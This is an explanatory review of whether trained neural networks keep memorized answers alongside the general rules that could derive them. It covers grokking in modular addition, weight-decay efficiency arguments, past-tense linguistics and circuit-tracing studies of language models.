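# Do trained neural networks keep memorized answers alongside the general rules that could derive them?

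## What it means to store an answer beside the rule that yields it

A neural network can answer a question correctly by lookup, using a stored link from that particular question to its answer, or by a rule, which is a computation that covers a whole class of questions, including ones that weren't in its training data. Networks often acquire lookups early and a rule later, and researchers disagree about what then happens to the lookups. Training might remove them, leave them in place, or never produce a single rule that could make them unnecessary. The disagreement also matters for predicting what a trained AI system will aim at, because training might leave it with one general aim, many specific ones, or both.

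### Networks and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function (such as replacing negative values with zero), and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

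Before training the weights are random, and the answers are no better than guesses. Training needs a set of examples with known answers and a measure of how badly the network does on them, the training loss. For a network that picks one answer from a fixed set, the usual loss starts by turning logits into probabilities:

probability of answer y = exp(logit of y) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all possible answers

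The loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over the training examples. It is ln 113, about 4.73, if the network spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers, and close to zero if the network puts nearly all of it on the correct one. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times.

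Many training runs add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the total like this:

total loss = training loss + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²

The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty on it. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero at every step, so a weight stays large only if the training loss keeps pushing it back out. Even so, the penalty may not remove a lookup that the network no longer needs. After the network gets every training example right, a larger logit for the correct answer still lowers the training loss by bringing that answer's probability closer to 1, so a lookup that merely agrees with the rule can still reduce the loss a little.

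A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. One network can contain several circuits for the same task. Varma and colleagues use a toy simulation in which the logits of two such circuits simply add, each with its own strength:

logit of y = (strength of rule × rule's logit for y) + (strength of lookup × lookup's logit for y)

In terms of the formula, a network stores an answer beside the rule when both terms raise the score of the same correct answer to the same question, though real networks are more complicated than the formula. To find out what a circuit contributes, researchers use ablation, which means switching off part of the network, often by setting its output to zero, and seeing what the network can no longer do.

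### A table and a rule for the same sums

Addition modulo 113 is ordinary addition, except that 113 is subtracted if the total reaches 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Each number runs from 0 to 112, which makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a small relative of the networks behind language models) on 30% of these questions, about 3,830, and held back the remaining 8,900 or so.

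A table of answers for this task would have 3,830 rows. The row for 100 + 50 holds 37 and doesn't help with 100 + 51. Every new training example needs a new row, and the network can only guess at sums outside the table. The network had enough room for such a table. The dimensions that Nanda and colleagues give come to roughly 225,000 weights, while a list of 3,830 answers, each one of 113 possibilities, takes about 26,000 bits.

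The rule that they found in the trained network looks nothing like school addition. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, and adding two numbers becomes turning through one angle and then the other. The network does this at several frequencies at once. At frequency k, the number a corresponds to the angle 2πka/113. The network represents the sines and cosines of the two separate angles and combines them, by the standard trigonometric identities, into the sine and cosine of their sum. Each candidate answer c then gets a logit that adds up terms of the form

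cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each of these cosine terms reaches its maximum of 1 at exactly one candidate, the c that equals a + b modulo 113, because only there is its angle zero or a whole number of turns. With one frequency, the right answer would be only slightly ahead, since two wrong answers always score above 0.998. The main network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each frequency gives its next-highest scores to different wrong answers, so adding the terms together leaves the right answer well ahead. The procedure is the same for every pair of numbers, so it also works for sums left out of training.

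### Three kinds of memorized item

A network has to memorize some answers because nothing else it has learned would yield them. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, give the name of the capital of France as an example. Other answers are exceptions to a rule. The English past-tense rule turns "jump" into "jumped", but it would turn "go" into "goed", so a network must store "went" as an exception to produce it. A third kind of answer is derivable, meaning that the network could work it out from a rule or from other facts it holds. Examples are "jumped" and 37 as the answer to 100 + 50 modulo 113.

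A stored answer can be redundant only if a rule could also derive it. A network has to store a fact like "Paris" or an exception like "went" to do its task, and finding these stored answers doesn't show whether it also stores "jumped", which it could produce by rule. This distinction is easy to miss because many of the studies cited in this debate deal with underivable facts or exceptions.

Farné and colleagues built a model that gives a clean example of this. Each training example is a random point in a space of many dimensions, labeled +1 or −1. A hidden rule determines the label for most examples, and a coin flip determines it for a fraction ε. The experimenters know which examples have coin-flip labels, but the learner does not have this information. They measure two errors. The memorization error is the share of coin-flip training examples that the trained learner gets wrong when tested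 on them again. The generalization error is how often the learner disagrees with the hidden rule on new points.

When ε was 0.1, a plain linear classifier could not keep both errors reasonably low, no matter how strongly training penalized large weights. A more flexible model, with far more capacity than the rule alone requires, could reproduce the coin-flip labels almost perfectly and still generalize well.

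So one trained model can contain both a rule and a set of lookups. But the memorization error counts only the coin-flip examples, which are the ones where lookups are useful. (Half of the coin flips match the rule's answer by chance, so a model with a perfect rule and no memory would have an error of 50%.) Neither score measures whether the model also keeps lookups for the examples that the rule already covers.

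Two copies of one lookup can also be mistaken for a lookup backed by a rule. A network might have two circuits that each link 100 + 50 to 37. The answer survives if either one is switched off, but neither can answer 100 + 51. A lookup is redundant in the sense used here only if the network also has a rule that derives the same answer and would give answers the network never stored. Evidence that a network has a backup for an answer is therefore incomplete until someone shows whether the backup is a rule or another lookup.

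### The same question in linguistics

Linguists argued over this long before anyone studied the inner workings of transformers. Ronald Langacker held that speakers keep both the rule and the familiar expressions it covers, writing in *The Rule Controversy* (1990) that rules "coexist in the grammar with any instantiating expressions that are learned and familiar". Frederick Newmeyer, in the mailing-list discussion *Rule-List Fallacy*, credits Langacker with naming the opposite assumption, that a list must be discarded once a rule is found that covers its entries. The past tense became the standard test case. Pinker, in *Words and Rules*, argued that a rule produces regular forms such as "walked" while memory supplies the 180 or so irregular ones. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland had built a network that learned several hundred verbs of both sorts with a single mechanism and no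 separate rule. Pinker replied by trying it on invented verbs. People readily add "-ed" even to a verb as odd as "ploamph", but the network, given unusual verbs, produced blends such as "treelilt" for "trilb".

Alegre and Gordon (1999), in *Frequency Effects and the Representational Status of Regular Inflections*, tested whether people also store regular forms, a question Pinker's division of labour leaves open. They timed people as they decided whether strings of letters were English words. If the mind assembles "walked" afresh each time, the speed should depend on how common the whole family is ("walk", "walks", "walked", "walking") and not on how common "walked" itself is. They held the family's frequency nearly constant and varied that of the particular form. The form's own frequency made a difference only above about six occurrences per million words, which suggests that people store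 the common regular forms and assemble the rare ones. The stored forms would then be redundant, since the rule could also produce them. Alegre and Gordon note that this inference is not conclusive, because some models with no separate rule predict a similar threshold.

### Telling a lookup from a rule

People use frequency effects as indirect evidence because a correct answer is almost no help in telling whether it was stored or derived by a rule. Haspelmath (2008), in *Rule-List Fallacy*, quotes the psycholinguist Brian MacWhinney as saying that when a person uses a particular form, "one seldom knows whether rules or lists applied". The same problem arises with networks on their training examples, where a perfect table and a perfect rule give the same answers and, if their logits match, the same training loss.

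The arithmetic network reached 100% accuracy on its training sums early on. Its accuracy on the held-back sums stayed low until around the 10,000th pass through the data, then climbed to nearly 100%, a late jump known as grokking. Training accuracy alone would not have revealed this change, because it stayed flat throughout.

Researchers use four tests to get further:

- They ask questions from outside the training set, where a lookup has nothing to offer and only a rule can reliably beat chance.
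- They train on some deliberately wrong labels, such as 100 + 50 = 12, and check whether the network gives back the false answer, which only a lookup could supply.
- They ablate one route to an answer and see whether the answer survives by another.
- They change a source fact, one of the facts from which an answer follows, and see whether the answer changes too, as the capital of the state containing Dallas should if Dallas moves to another state.

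None of these is decisive alone. Success on unseen sums proves that a rule exists, but the network could pass with all 3,830 lookups still stored. Wrong labels prove only that a network can store exceptions, which is the same limitation the coin-flip labels had.

Ablation is the most direct test, provided that researchers check the right examples afterwards. Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions in the network's activity that carry the rule's five frequencies (a sine and a cosine for each). The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly, so the network clearly depended on its rule. To look for surviving lookups, they removed the five frequencies from the logits and scored what was left on the training sums only. A table of memorized answers should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so losing five would hardly hurt it, whereas the rule would fail. If the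 training sums still come out right, something other than the rule is producing the answers. Any ablation can miss a lookup that shares weights or activity with the rule, because removing the rule would damage the lookup too.

The source-fact test suits language models, which hold many facts that follow from others. It has no obvious use in modular addition, where no single stored fact determines a sum. If an answer stays the same after researchers change the source fact, that suggests the network looked the answer up, but only if the change fully replaced the old fact. A network with two copies of the source fact may still derive the old answer from the unchanged copy.

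### Three views

On the first view, once a network has learned a rule that works, further training removes the stored answers that the rule has made redundant. On the second, a trained network keeps using both stored answers and rules, often for the same question. On the third, most of what looks like a general rule is a collection of partial rules, each covering some of the inputs, and the network never learns the single rule that could have replaced its stored answers.

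## The view that the rule replaces the stored answers

If this view is right, a network's stored answers are temporary. The network memorizes its training examples first because memorizing is quick, and learns a rule more slowly. Weight decay then gradually removes the stored answers, since the rule already gives the right ones. The best evidence comes from small networks that do modular arithmetic, where researchers know every possible question and can track the rule and the memorized answers separately during training.

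### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the late jump from memorizing to generalizing. They trained small transformers to fill in the missing cells of operation tables. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7.

In their best-known run, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It answered nearly all the training examples correctly within 1,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). It made almost no progress on the other half until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get those answers right. Most engineers would have stopped the run long before then. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that the OpenAI team had let a network train that long by accident.

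The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. On a task about combining permutations, when networks trained on 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%. The time needed to memorize hardly changed. For some operations, the networks never generalized: with x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even networks trained on 95% of the table only memorized the entries they saw. The replacement view can therefore apply only where a network finds a rule. Even there, accuracy curves like these can show that the network learned a rule, but not what happened to the stored answers.

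### Following one sum through the network

To find that out, Nanda and colleagues used what they had learned about their network's rule for addition modulo 113, which adds numbers as angles. For 100 + 50, which gives 37, the calculation at frequency k = 14 goes like this:

1. The first layer of weights gives each number the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 100 corresponds to 14 × 100 ÷ 113 turns. Whole turns make no difference, which leaves 44/113 of a turn, or 140.2°, with cosine −0.768 and sine 0.640. The number 50 comes to 22/113 of a turn, or 70.1°, with cosine 0.341 and sine 0.940.
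2. The middle layers multiply these values together. The cosine of the combined angle is (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864. Its sine is (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.504. Those are the cosine and sine of 210.3°, the sum of the two angles.
3. The output weights contain a cosine and a sine for every candidate answer. The network multiplies cosine by cosine and sine by sine, and adds the two products. The candidate 37 also sits at 210.3°, so it scores 1. The candidate 45 sits at 207.1° and scores 0.998.
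4. The network does the same at its other four frequencies and adds up the scores. The candidate 45 gets −0.990 at k = 35, 0.819 at k = 41, 0.986 at k = 42 and −0.418 at k = 52. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 finishes with 5 points and 45 with about 1.4.

Terms of this form accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained network's logits.

### Measuring the rule and the memory separately

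Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to examine earlier versions of the same network. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except the five frequencies and a constant, so it falls as the rule becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss tests for surviving lookups. It is the loss on the training sums after deleting the five frequencies, and it is low while the lookups can still answer those sums alone.

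Training went through three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on held-back sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the 8,000 passes of circuit formation, the ordinary loss curves barely change, with training loss low and held-back loss high. But excluded loss rises, which means that the rest of the network gets worse at producing the training answers without the rule. This is the most direct evidence that lookups disappear, because the network could produce those answers without the five frequencies at pass 1,400 and later could no longer do so.

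Excluded loss has stopped rising by the last phase, although the name "clean-up" suggests that the lookups go then. The evidence for clean-up is that the sum of the squared weights drops sharply and the weights concentrate on fewer frequencies. The remaining memory seems to be mostly noise that no longer answers the training sums but still disturbs the scores for unseen ones. Partway through training, Nanda and colleagues could make the network more accurate just by deleting everything outside the five frequencies. So the rule was good enough to generalize before the whole network did, and accuracy jumped suddenly when the noise went.

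A little of the memorization remained in the finished network, where the same deletion still cut the loss by 70%, though from an already tiny 0.00000024. Four more runs from different random starting weights went through the same three phases.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, saw a similar sequence in a simpler network that added modulo 23, but they describe the memorized state as an impure version of the final rule. Each neuron (a single unit within a layer) carries a mixture of frequencies while the network memorizes, and weight decay later removes all but the strongest. If they are right, clean-up in their network refined one solution rather than deleting a separate table, and the description of two circuits side by side is only approximate, even in a task this simple.

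### Why weight decay would favour the rule

Varma and colleagues explain the replacement through circuit efficiency, meaning how large a logit a circuit produces for a given parameter norm. Raising the correct logits keeps lowering the training loss, but weight decay penalizes the larger weights this requires. If the rule produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm, shifting weight from the stored answers to the rule lowers the total loss, so gradient descent tends to make that shift.

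In a toy simulation, this was enough to produce grokking. The lookup circuit needed twice the parameter norm of the rule to produce the same logits, but it learned faster. It grew first, and the rule began to take over at around step 2,500. When the rule was the less efficient of the two, it never grew. When both learned equally fast, the rule was strong from the start and there was no delay.

The simulation assumes that the rule needs less weight than a lookup table. In a real network, this would depend on the number of training examples. A rule that already gives the right answer for a new example doesn't need to change, but a lookup table needs another row, which takes more weight. The table should therefore need less weight than the rule with a handful of examples, and more with thousands. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two need equal weight the critical dataset size.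 Stronger weight decay should not change this size, because it multiplies the penalty on both solutions by the same factor.

Earlier results from Nanda and colleagues roughly fit this. With 60% or more of the sums to learn from, their networks generalized without a separate period of memorizing. With 10% or 20%, they had not generalized after 40,000 passes. The 20% runs fit the theory less well, because 20% is about 2,550 sums and Varma and colleagues put the crossing point below 1,500, but those networks may have needed more time.

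### Pricing the table and the rule

To measure how much parameter norm each kind of circuit needs to produce a given logit, Varma and colleagues trained networks that contained only one kind. They made memory-only networks by training on random labels, which a network can only store. They made rule-only networks by training on large sets of correct sums, and kept those in which the trigonometric pattern accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. They repeated this with different dataset sizes, strengths of weight decay and random starting weights, and recorded each network's parameter norm and its logit for the correct answer.

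As predicted, the parameter norm needed to produce a given logit grew with dataset size in memory-only networks and stayed the same in rule-only networks. However, individual runs varied so much that some memory-only networks were more efficient than some rule-only ones.

The experiment with random labels also didn't measure what a network needs to keep a redundant lookup. It measured what a network needs when a lookup table must produce every answer alone. A lookup beside a working rule has much less to do, since it only adds a little to a logit that is already high.

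### Ungrokking

The theory also predicts that if a network has learned the rule and training continues on a set smaller than the critical size, the network will go back to memorizing, because the table of stored answers becomes the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.

The researchers trained networks on all 12,769 sums until the networks computed them by rule, then continued training on a small subset and tested the sums they had dropped. In one set of 70 runs, the subsets ranged from 390 to 1,494 sums. With the smallest subsets, the networks still got every sum in the subset right, but their accuracy on the others fell to nearly zero. With larger subsets the networks kept the rule, and with a few in between their accuracy was middling. The drop came at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay tried. This loss of the rule, called ungrokking,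 also occurred in other modular arithmetic tasks and in permutation tasks, and in most of these the strength of weight decay again made no difference to the subset size at which it happened.

Ungrokking is the best evidence for the efficiency account. Networks often lose old skills when they train on something new, so forgetting alone is not surprising. But here the researchers only removed training examples, and the theory had predicted that the threshold would be sharp and would not depend on weight decay.

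It also changes what proponents of the replacement view can claim. These networks replaced a general rule that worked perfectly with a few hundred memorized answers, because memorizing was more efficient. On this account, training keeps whatever is most efficient for the current training examples, so it would favor a list of answers over a rule that covers only a few of them.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) seems to conflict with the point about weight decay. It reports that below a weight decay of about 1, networks fail to generalize however long they train. That can't be true of every set-up, because Nanda and colleagues saw grokking at 0.3, and Power and colleagues saw it with no weight decay. Kataria also started from untrained networks, where the rule has to form first, whereas ungrokking experiments test whether an existing rule survives.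 Another of Kataria's results supports the efficiency account. By the time a typical network generalized, its weights had shrunk to 42% of their memorizing size.

### How much memory is left

Varma and colleagues expect training to end in a mixture of a strong rule and a weak memory, so they do not claim that the lookups vanish. According to their theorem on how weight is split between circuits, the weaker circuit can keep a share under some conditions.

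When the rule and the stored answers are about equally efficient, networks visibly mix the two. The researchers trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 sums each, just above the critical size. At least six ended with partial accuracy on unseen sums, one of them at 83%. Another stayed at about 55% for ten million passes before it generalized fully. With larger datasets, the rule contributes far more than the stored answers. Across the sizes tested, the ratio of the rule's logit to the memory's logit changed smoothly over six orders of magnitude.

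That ratio depends on a doubtful measure of memory. Nobody knows how these networks store their lookups, so Varma and colleagues could not measure the memory directly. They calculated how much of the logits fitted the trigonometric pattern, over all 56 possible frequencies, and counted the rest as memory. They acknowledge that this overestimates the rule and underestimates the memory. On training sums, the rule and the lookups both raise the logit of the right answer, so some of what the lookups contribute also fits the pattern.

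The measure can wrongly count stored answers as part of the rule. Suppose a network has only a table, which adds one point to the score of the right answer for each training sum. The measure would attribute about 30% of each point to the rule if the table covered 30% of all sums, and nearly all of it if the table covered every sum. This happens because the trigonometric pattern, added up over all 56 frequencies, is high for the right answer and equally low for all the others, as the output of a complete table would be.

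Excluded loss is better in this respect, because it deletes only the five frequencies that the network uses, which would remove just a few per cent of such a table. But it can't rule out a weak memory either. A lookup that raised the right logit by 0.1 would lower excluded loss only from 4.73, the level of pure guessing, to 4.63. So the experiments support only the conclusion that any memory left after grokking can't answer the training sums by itself. They don't establish full replacement, because that memory may still add a little to answers that the rule already gives.

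The critical dataset size is also less clear-cut than the theory suggests. When Varma and colleagues cut the training data to 800–1,000 sums, networks that started with the rule kept about 70% accuracy. A network trained from scratch needed around 2,000 sums to reach the same accuracy. If circuit efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point would not matter. They conclude that the idea of a critical dataset size is oversimplified, because a network's history affects which circuits it finds.

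Some networks may learn the rule without first memorizing the answers. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on modular division and measured how long each size took to learn the rule and how long it took to memorize an equal amount of random data. Small networks learned the rule faster than they could memorize, and they generalized without delay even when they had room to store the whole training set. Larger networks memorized faster, and grokking appeared at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than learning the rule. When a network learns the rule first, it may have no stored answers to discard, though Song and Ye point out that some memorizing could still happen along the way.

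### From arithmetic to language

The most serious objection is that modular addition offers a network two very different solutions, a table of answers that it learns quickly and a much more efficient rule that it learns slowly. Varma and colleagues say their explanation relies on there being no solutions in between. Predicting text takes spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expect the circuits for all this to differ widely in learning speed and efficiency, with no single moment when one replaces another.

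Two studies from 2025 looked for something like grokking in language models. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten versions of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights, saved at different points in its training. They counted a passage as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. Scores on related test questions rose only later, and the delay varied by subject and by group of passages.

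OLMoE is built from many sub-networks called experts, and each input passes through only a few of them, so Li and colleagues compared the routes that different memorized passages took. The routes became less similar while the model was memorizing. Afterwards they became more similar, except in the final layer, even though the loss on those passages hardly changed. This is consistent with the model shifting from storing each passage separately towards using shared computation.

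Li and colleagues' result is still far from showing that a stored answer disappeared. OLMoE saw most of its training text about once, so its loss on a passage could settle at a low level before it had read that passage. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and the text they call "memorized" can therefore include text the model predicts by generalizing. They also focused on test questions that the model answered consistently by the end of training, which makes a late improvement more likely to appear. Two passages can also share a route while the model keeps a separate lookup for each, since one expert can hold many lookups. Li and colleagues did not switch off the shared computation to see whether the old answers survived, a test that Nanda and colleagues ran for addition.

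In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights, on datasets of different sizes. They trained some on random strings, which have no patterns to generalize, and found that a model can store about 3.6 bits per weight. On real text, models memorized more as the dataset grew, until they reached capacity. Models trained on still larger datasets memorized less and generalized more. This suggests that a shortage of space is a second pressure against storing answers, and it would matter most for models that train on far more text than they can store. But the study compares separate models trained on different amounts of text, so it doesn't show whether a single model gives up answers it has already stored.

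Morris and colleagues' measure also leaves out stored answers that a rule could derive. To separate memorization from generalization, they compare each model with a larger one trained on much more text, and count as memorized only what the larger model could not have predicted. They say a model's answer to 2¹⁰⁰ should count as generalization, because language models are expected to do simple arithmetic. A model that had stored that number would get the same score as one that worked it out. A fall in measured memorization therefore means that the model holds fewer details that can't be derived, and it could happen while every redundant lookup stayed in place.

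## The view that stored answers and rules work side by side

On this view, a network that learns a rule can go on using the answers it stored earlier. The strongest evidence comes from language models, where researchers have traced individual answers back through the calculation and found more than one route to them. This evidence is harder to interpret than the evidence from modular addition, because nobody has a formula for the rules inside a language model. Researchers therefore can't delete the rule and measure how well the rest of the network performs. They have to find the routes, then work out whether each one retrieves a stored answer or derives it.

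### How researchers trace an answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such a model are hard to interpret, because each one usually takes part in several unrelated jobs. The Anthropic team therefore worked with a stand-in for the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method in detail, and in outline it has four steps:

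1. The researchers train a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's neurons. It uses a much larger number of units called features, only a few of which are active at once. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million. The researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it, which might all concern Texas.
2. They put the features in place of the neurons, which gives a replacement model. For the prompt they are studying, they copy the original model's attention patterns (the settings that move information from one word to another) and add a correction wherever the features get something wrong. On that prompt, the two models' outputs then match exactly.
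3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the logits. The contribution of feature s to feature t is the activity of s multiplied by the weight from s to t, and the contributions flowing into a feature simply add up.
4. They discard the features and links that have little influence on the answer, and group similar features by hand.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one answer to one prompt. It describes the replacement model, which could reach the same output as the original model by different means. To check a graph, the researchers suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

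### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have stored that answer from a similar sentence in its training text, or it could chain two facts together. The attribution graph contained the chain, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. Texas and that group together activated features that promote "Austin".

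Lindsey and colleagues then tested the chain in Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group of features that promotes capitals, it named something that wasn't a capital. In the most informative test, they kept the prompt unchanged, suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". A stored link from this sentence to "Austin" could not have produced that answer, so the model has a computation that takes a state and gives its capital. Swaps that replaced Texas with a place that isn't a US state needed stronger activation.

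The graph also contained links from the Dallas features to the Austin features that did not pass through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning in this example. If they are right, the model both looks up the answer and derives it, as the coexistence view claims.

The researchers found parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined, but many of these are not redundant ways of looking up the same answer. When a prompt asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, one route to "basketball" depends on features for Jordan, and another starts from the word "sport" and makes sports in general more likely answers. The second route helps, but it can't derive the answer because it can't get from Jordan's name to basketball.

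The interventions also don't show how much the Dallas shortcut contributes. Suppressing Dallas cuts off both routes because both start there. The Sacramento swap leaves Dallas active, so the shortcut was evidently too weak to keep "Austin" as the top answer, but the swap also pushed the model towards another answer. Even suppressing Texas alone wouldn't isolate the shortcut's contribution, because Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppose the derivation adds 4 to Austin's logit and the shortcut adds 1. Setting Texas to zero would remove the 4 and leave the shortcut's 1. Reversing its activity would turn the 4 into −4, for a total of −3, and the shortcut would seem to have disappeared.

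The study also doesn't show how common such shortcuts are. The researchers estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they say that even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

### Is the direct link real?

The link from Dallas to Austin may exist only in the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues also built replacement models for a small 18-layer language model, and the largest chose the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones where the original was more than 80% confident. The corrections for a particular prompt make the replacement's output match the original's, but they don't guarantee that both models reach it by the same steps.

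Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can add a lookup that the original network never had. The original network computed absolute values with the same pair of operations for every number and stored nothing about any particular input. Olah made one input recur in about 5% of the transcoder's training data, and the transcoder developed a feature that recognized this input and produced its answer. The input had three non-zero numbers, so one stored feature could replace three, which training favors because it penalizes active features. Sentences that link Dallas, Texas and Austin presumably recur in ordinary text too. Olah also found that an extra training term could remove the false feature, and calls the note very preliminary.

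Cross-layer transcoders, the type used in the Haiku study, have a further problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports on a small network that computes a true-or-false function in several known steps. The transcoder could rewrite those steps as a sum of one-step paths that gave the same outputs. A feature in an early layer can write to every later layer. Once it is active, writing to one more layer adds little to the penalty, while a separate feature for the middle step would add much more. So part of what Texas contributes to "Austin" could appear in the graph as a direct link from Dallas.

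These problems weaken the evidence for the shortcut much more than the evidence for the derivation. The Sacramento swap took place in Claude itself, and a tool that tends to skip middle steps is unlikely to have added one that wasn't there. But skipping a middle step would produce a false direct link, which is what the shortcut could be.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, traced the Dallas question through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, without using transcoders. They automatically sorted the neurons into 64 clusters by which words in the prompt drove them and which answers they promoted. Without any intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When they set a cluster labelled "capital city first token" to zero, the top answer became "Texas", as if the model had stopped after the first step. When they set the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas"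 to zero, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.

"Austin" was still the most likely answer. A shortcut would explain this, but so would a few Texas neurons that the sorting had put in other clusters. The model may also have compensated for the missing neurons, a possibility that complicates any ablation experiment.

### When later layers make up for a loss

Language models can sometimes compensate when researchers switch off, or ablate, part of them, an effect known as self-repair. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) describe two earlier findings of self-repair in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2, a small model, picks the right name to complete a sentence. They found "backup heads", components that do the same job as the main ones but become active only when those are disrupted.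 In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that models start using redundant components after an ablation, and called this the hydra effect.

Self-repair makes the results of a single ablation misleading. Suppose a main component adds 3 to the right answer's logit, and a later backup adds 2, but only when the main component is ablated. Ablating the main component then lowers the logit by only 1, so it seems to matter a third as much as it does. Ablating only the backup changes nothing, so the backup seems not to matter. Researchers would have to ablate both to see that the answer depends on them.

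If a model still answers correctly after researchers switch off a rule, it may be using a lookup that was contributing all along, or a backup that began contributing only because the rule was off. A backup that does nothing in normal running is weaker evidence that stored answers and rules work side by side. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by measuring what each part contributes before they switch anything off.

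### Several routes to one fact

Hochman and colleagues then measured how often a model has more than one way to retrieve a fact. They used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and looked for the path, meaning the smallest set of layers that had to process the name for the model to answer "German". They tested a layer by replacing its activity with activity from the same question about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need that layer. They skipped as many layers as possible, then searched again without restricting how deep in the model the path could end.

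They ran the search on 2,000 prompts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and found an alternative working path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The alternative paths were longer and ended deeper in the model. In Llama, the main path ended on average between the fourth and fifth of 32 layers, and the alternative around the fourteenth. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could also join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. Their search didn't try every combination of layers, so there are probably more paths than they found.

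At most, these results show that a model stores the same fact more than once. A model has to store something about Merkel to name her mother tongue, and neither path needs to use a general rule. The fact may even be stored only once, since a model could reach it through different layers. A few paths could involve a derivation, such as inferring "German" from Merkel's nationality, but the experiment wasn't designed to detect that.

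Hochman and colleagues also say they don't know whether models normally use the alternative paths or whether the paths are left over from training. If they are left over, that would be evidence against the idea that training reliably removes what a network no longer needs, but it wouldn't show that the model uses two routes at once.

### One fact stored separately for different tasks

A model may also store the same fact more than once because the fact appears in different kinds of question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested facts such as the capital of France using open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions, true-or-false statements and two-hop questions that depended on the fact. For each fact and type of question, they searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads whose removal would spoil the model's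 answer without affecting other facts or the same fact in other types of question.

Elhelo and colleagues found such sets in all four models they examined. In one test, on the official languages of countries in the open model OLMo-2-7B, removing a set reduced accuracy on its own type of question by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on other types of question and on other facts fell by no more than 8%. The researchers had required the sets not to overlap, but they hardly overlapped even without that requirement. Still, a search that rewards separation will select the most separate sets it can find, and the researchers acknowledge that other parts of the model may contribute to the same answers.

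The way models acquire facts gives some independent support. The researchers examined 105 saved versions of another model, OLMo-3-7B, from different points in its training. If all types of question drew on the same stored copy of a fact, a model that could use the fact to answer one type should also be able to use it for any other type it had already mastered. This prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 cases, and slightly more often in a model with 32 billion weights.

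Here the model uses several lookups for one fact, but they aren't spare copies of each other, as Elhelo and colleagues themselves point out. If they were interchangeable, removing one would do little harm. No derivation backs them up either, at least when the model has to answer immediately.

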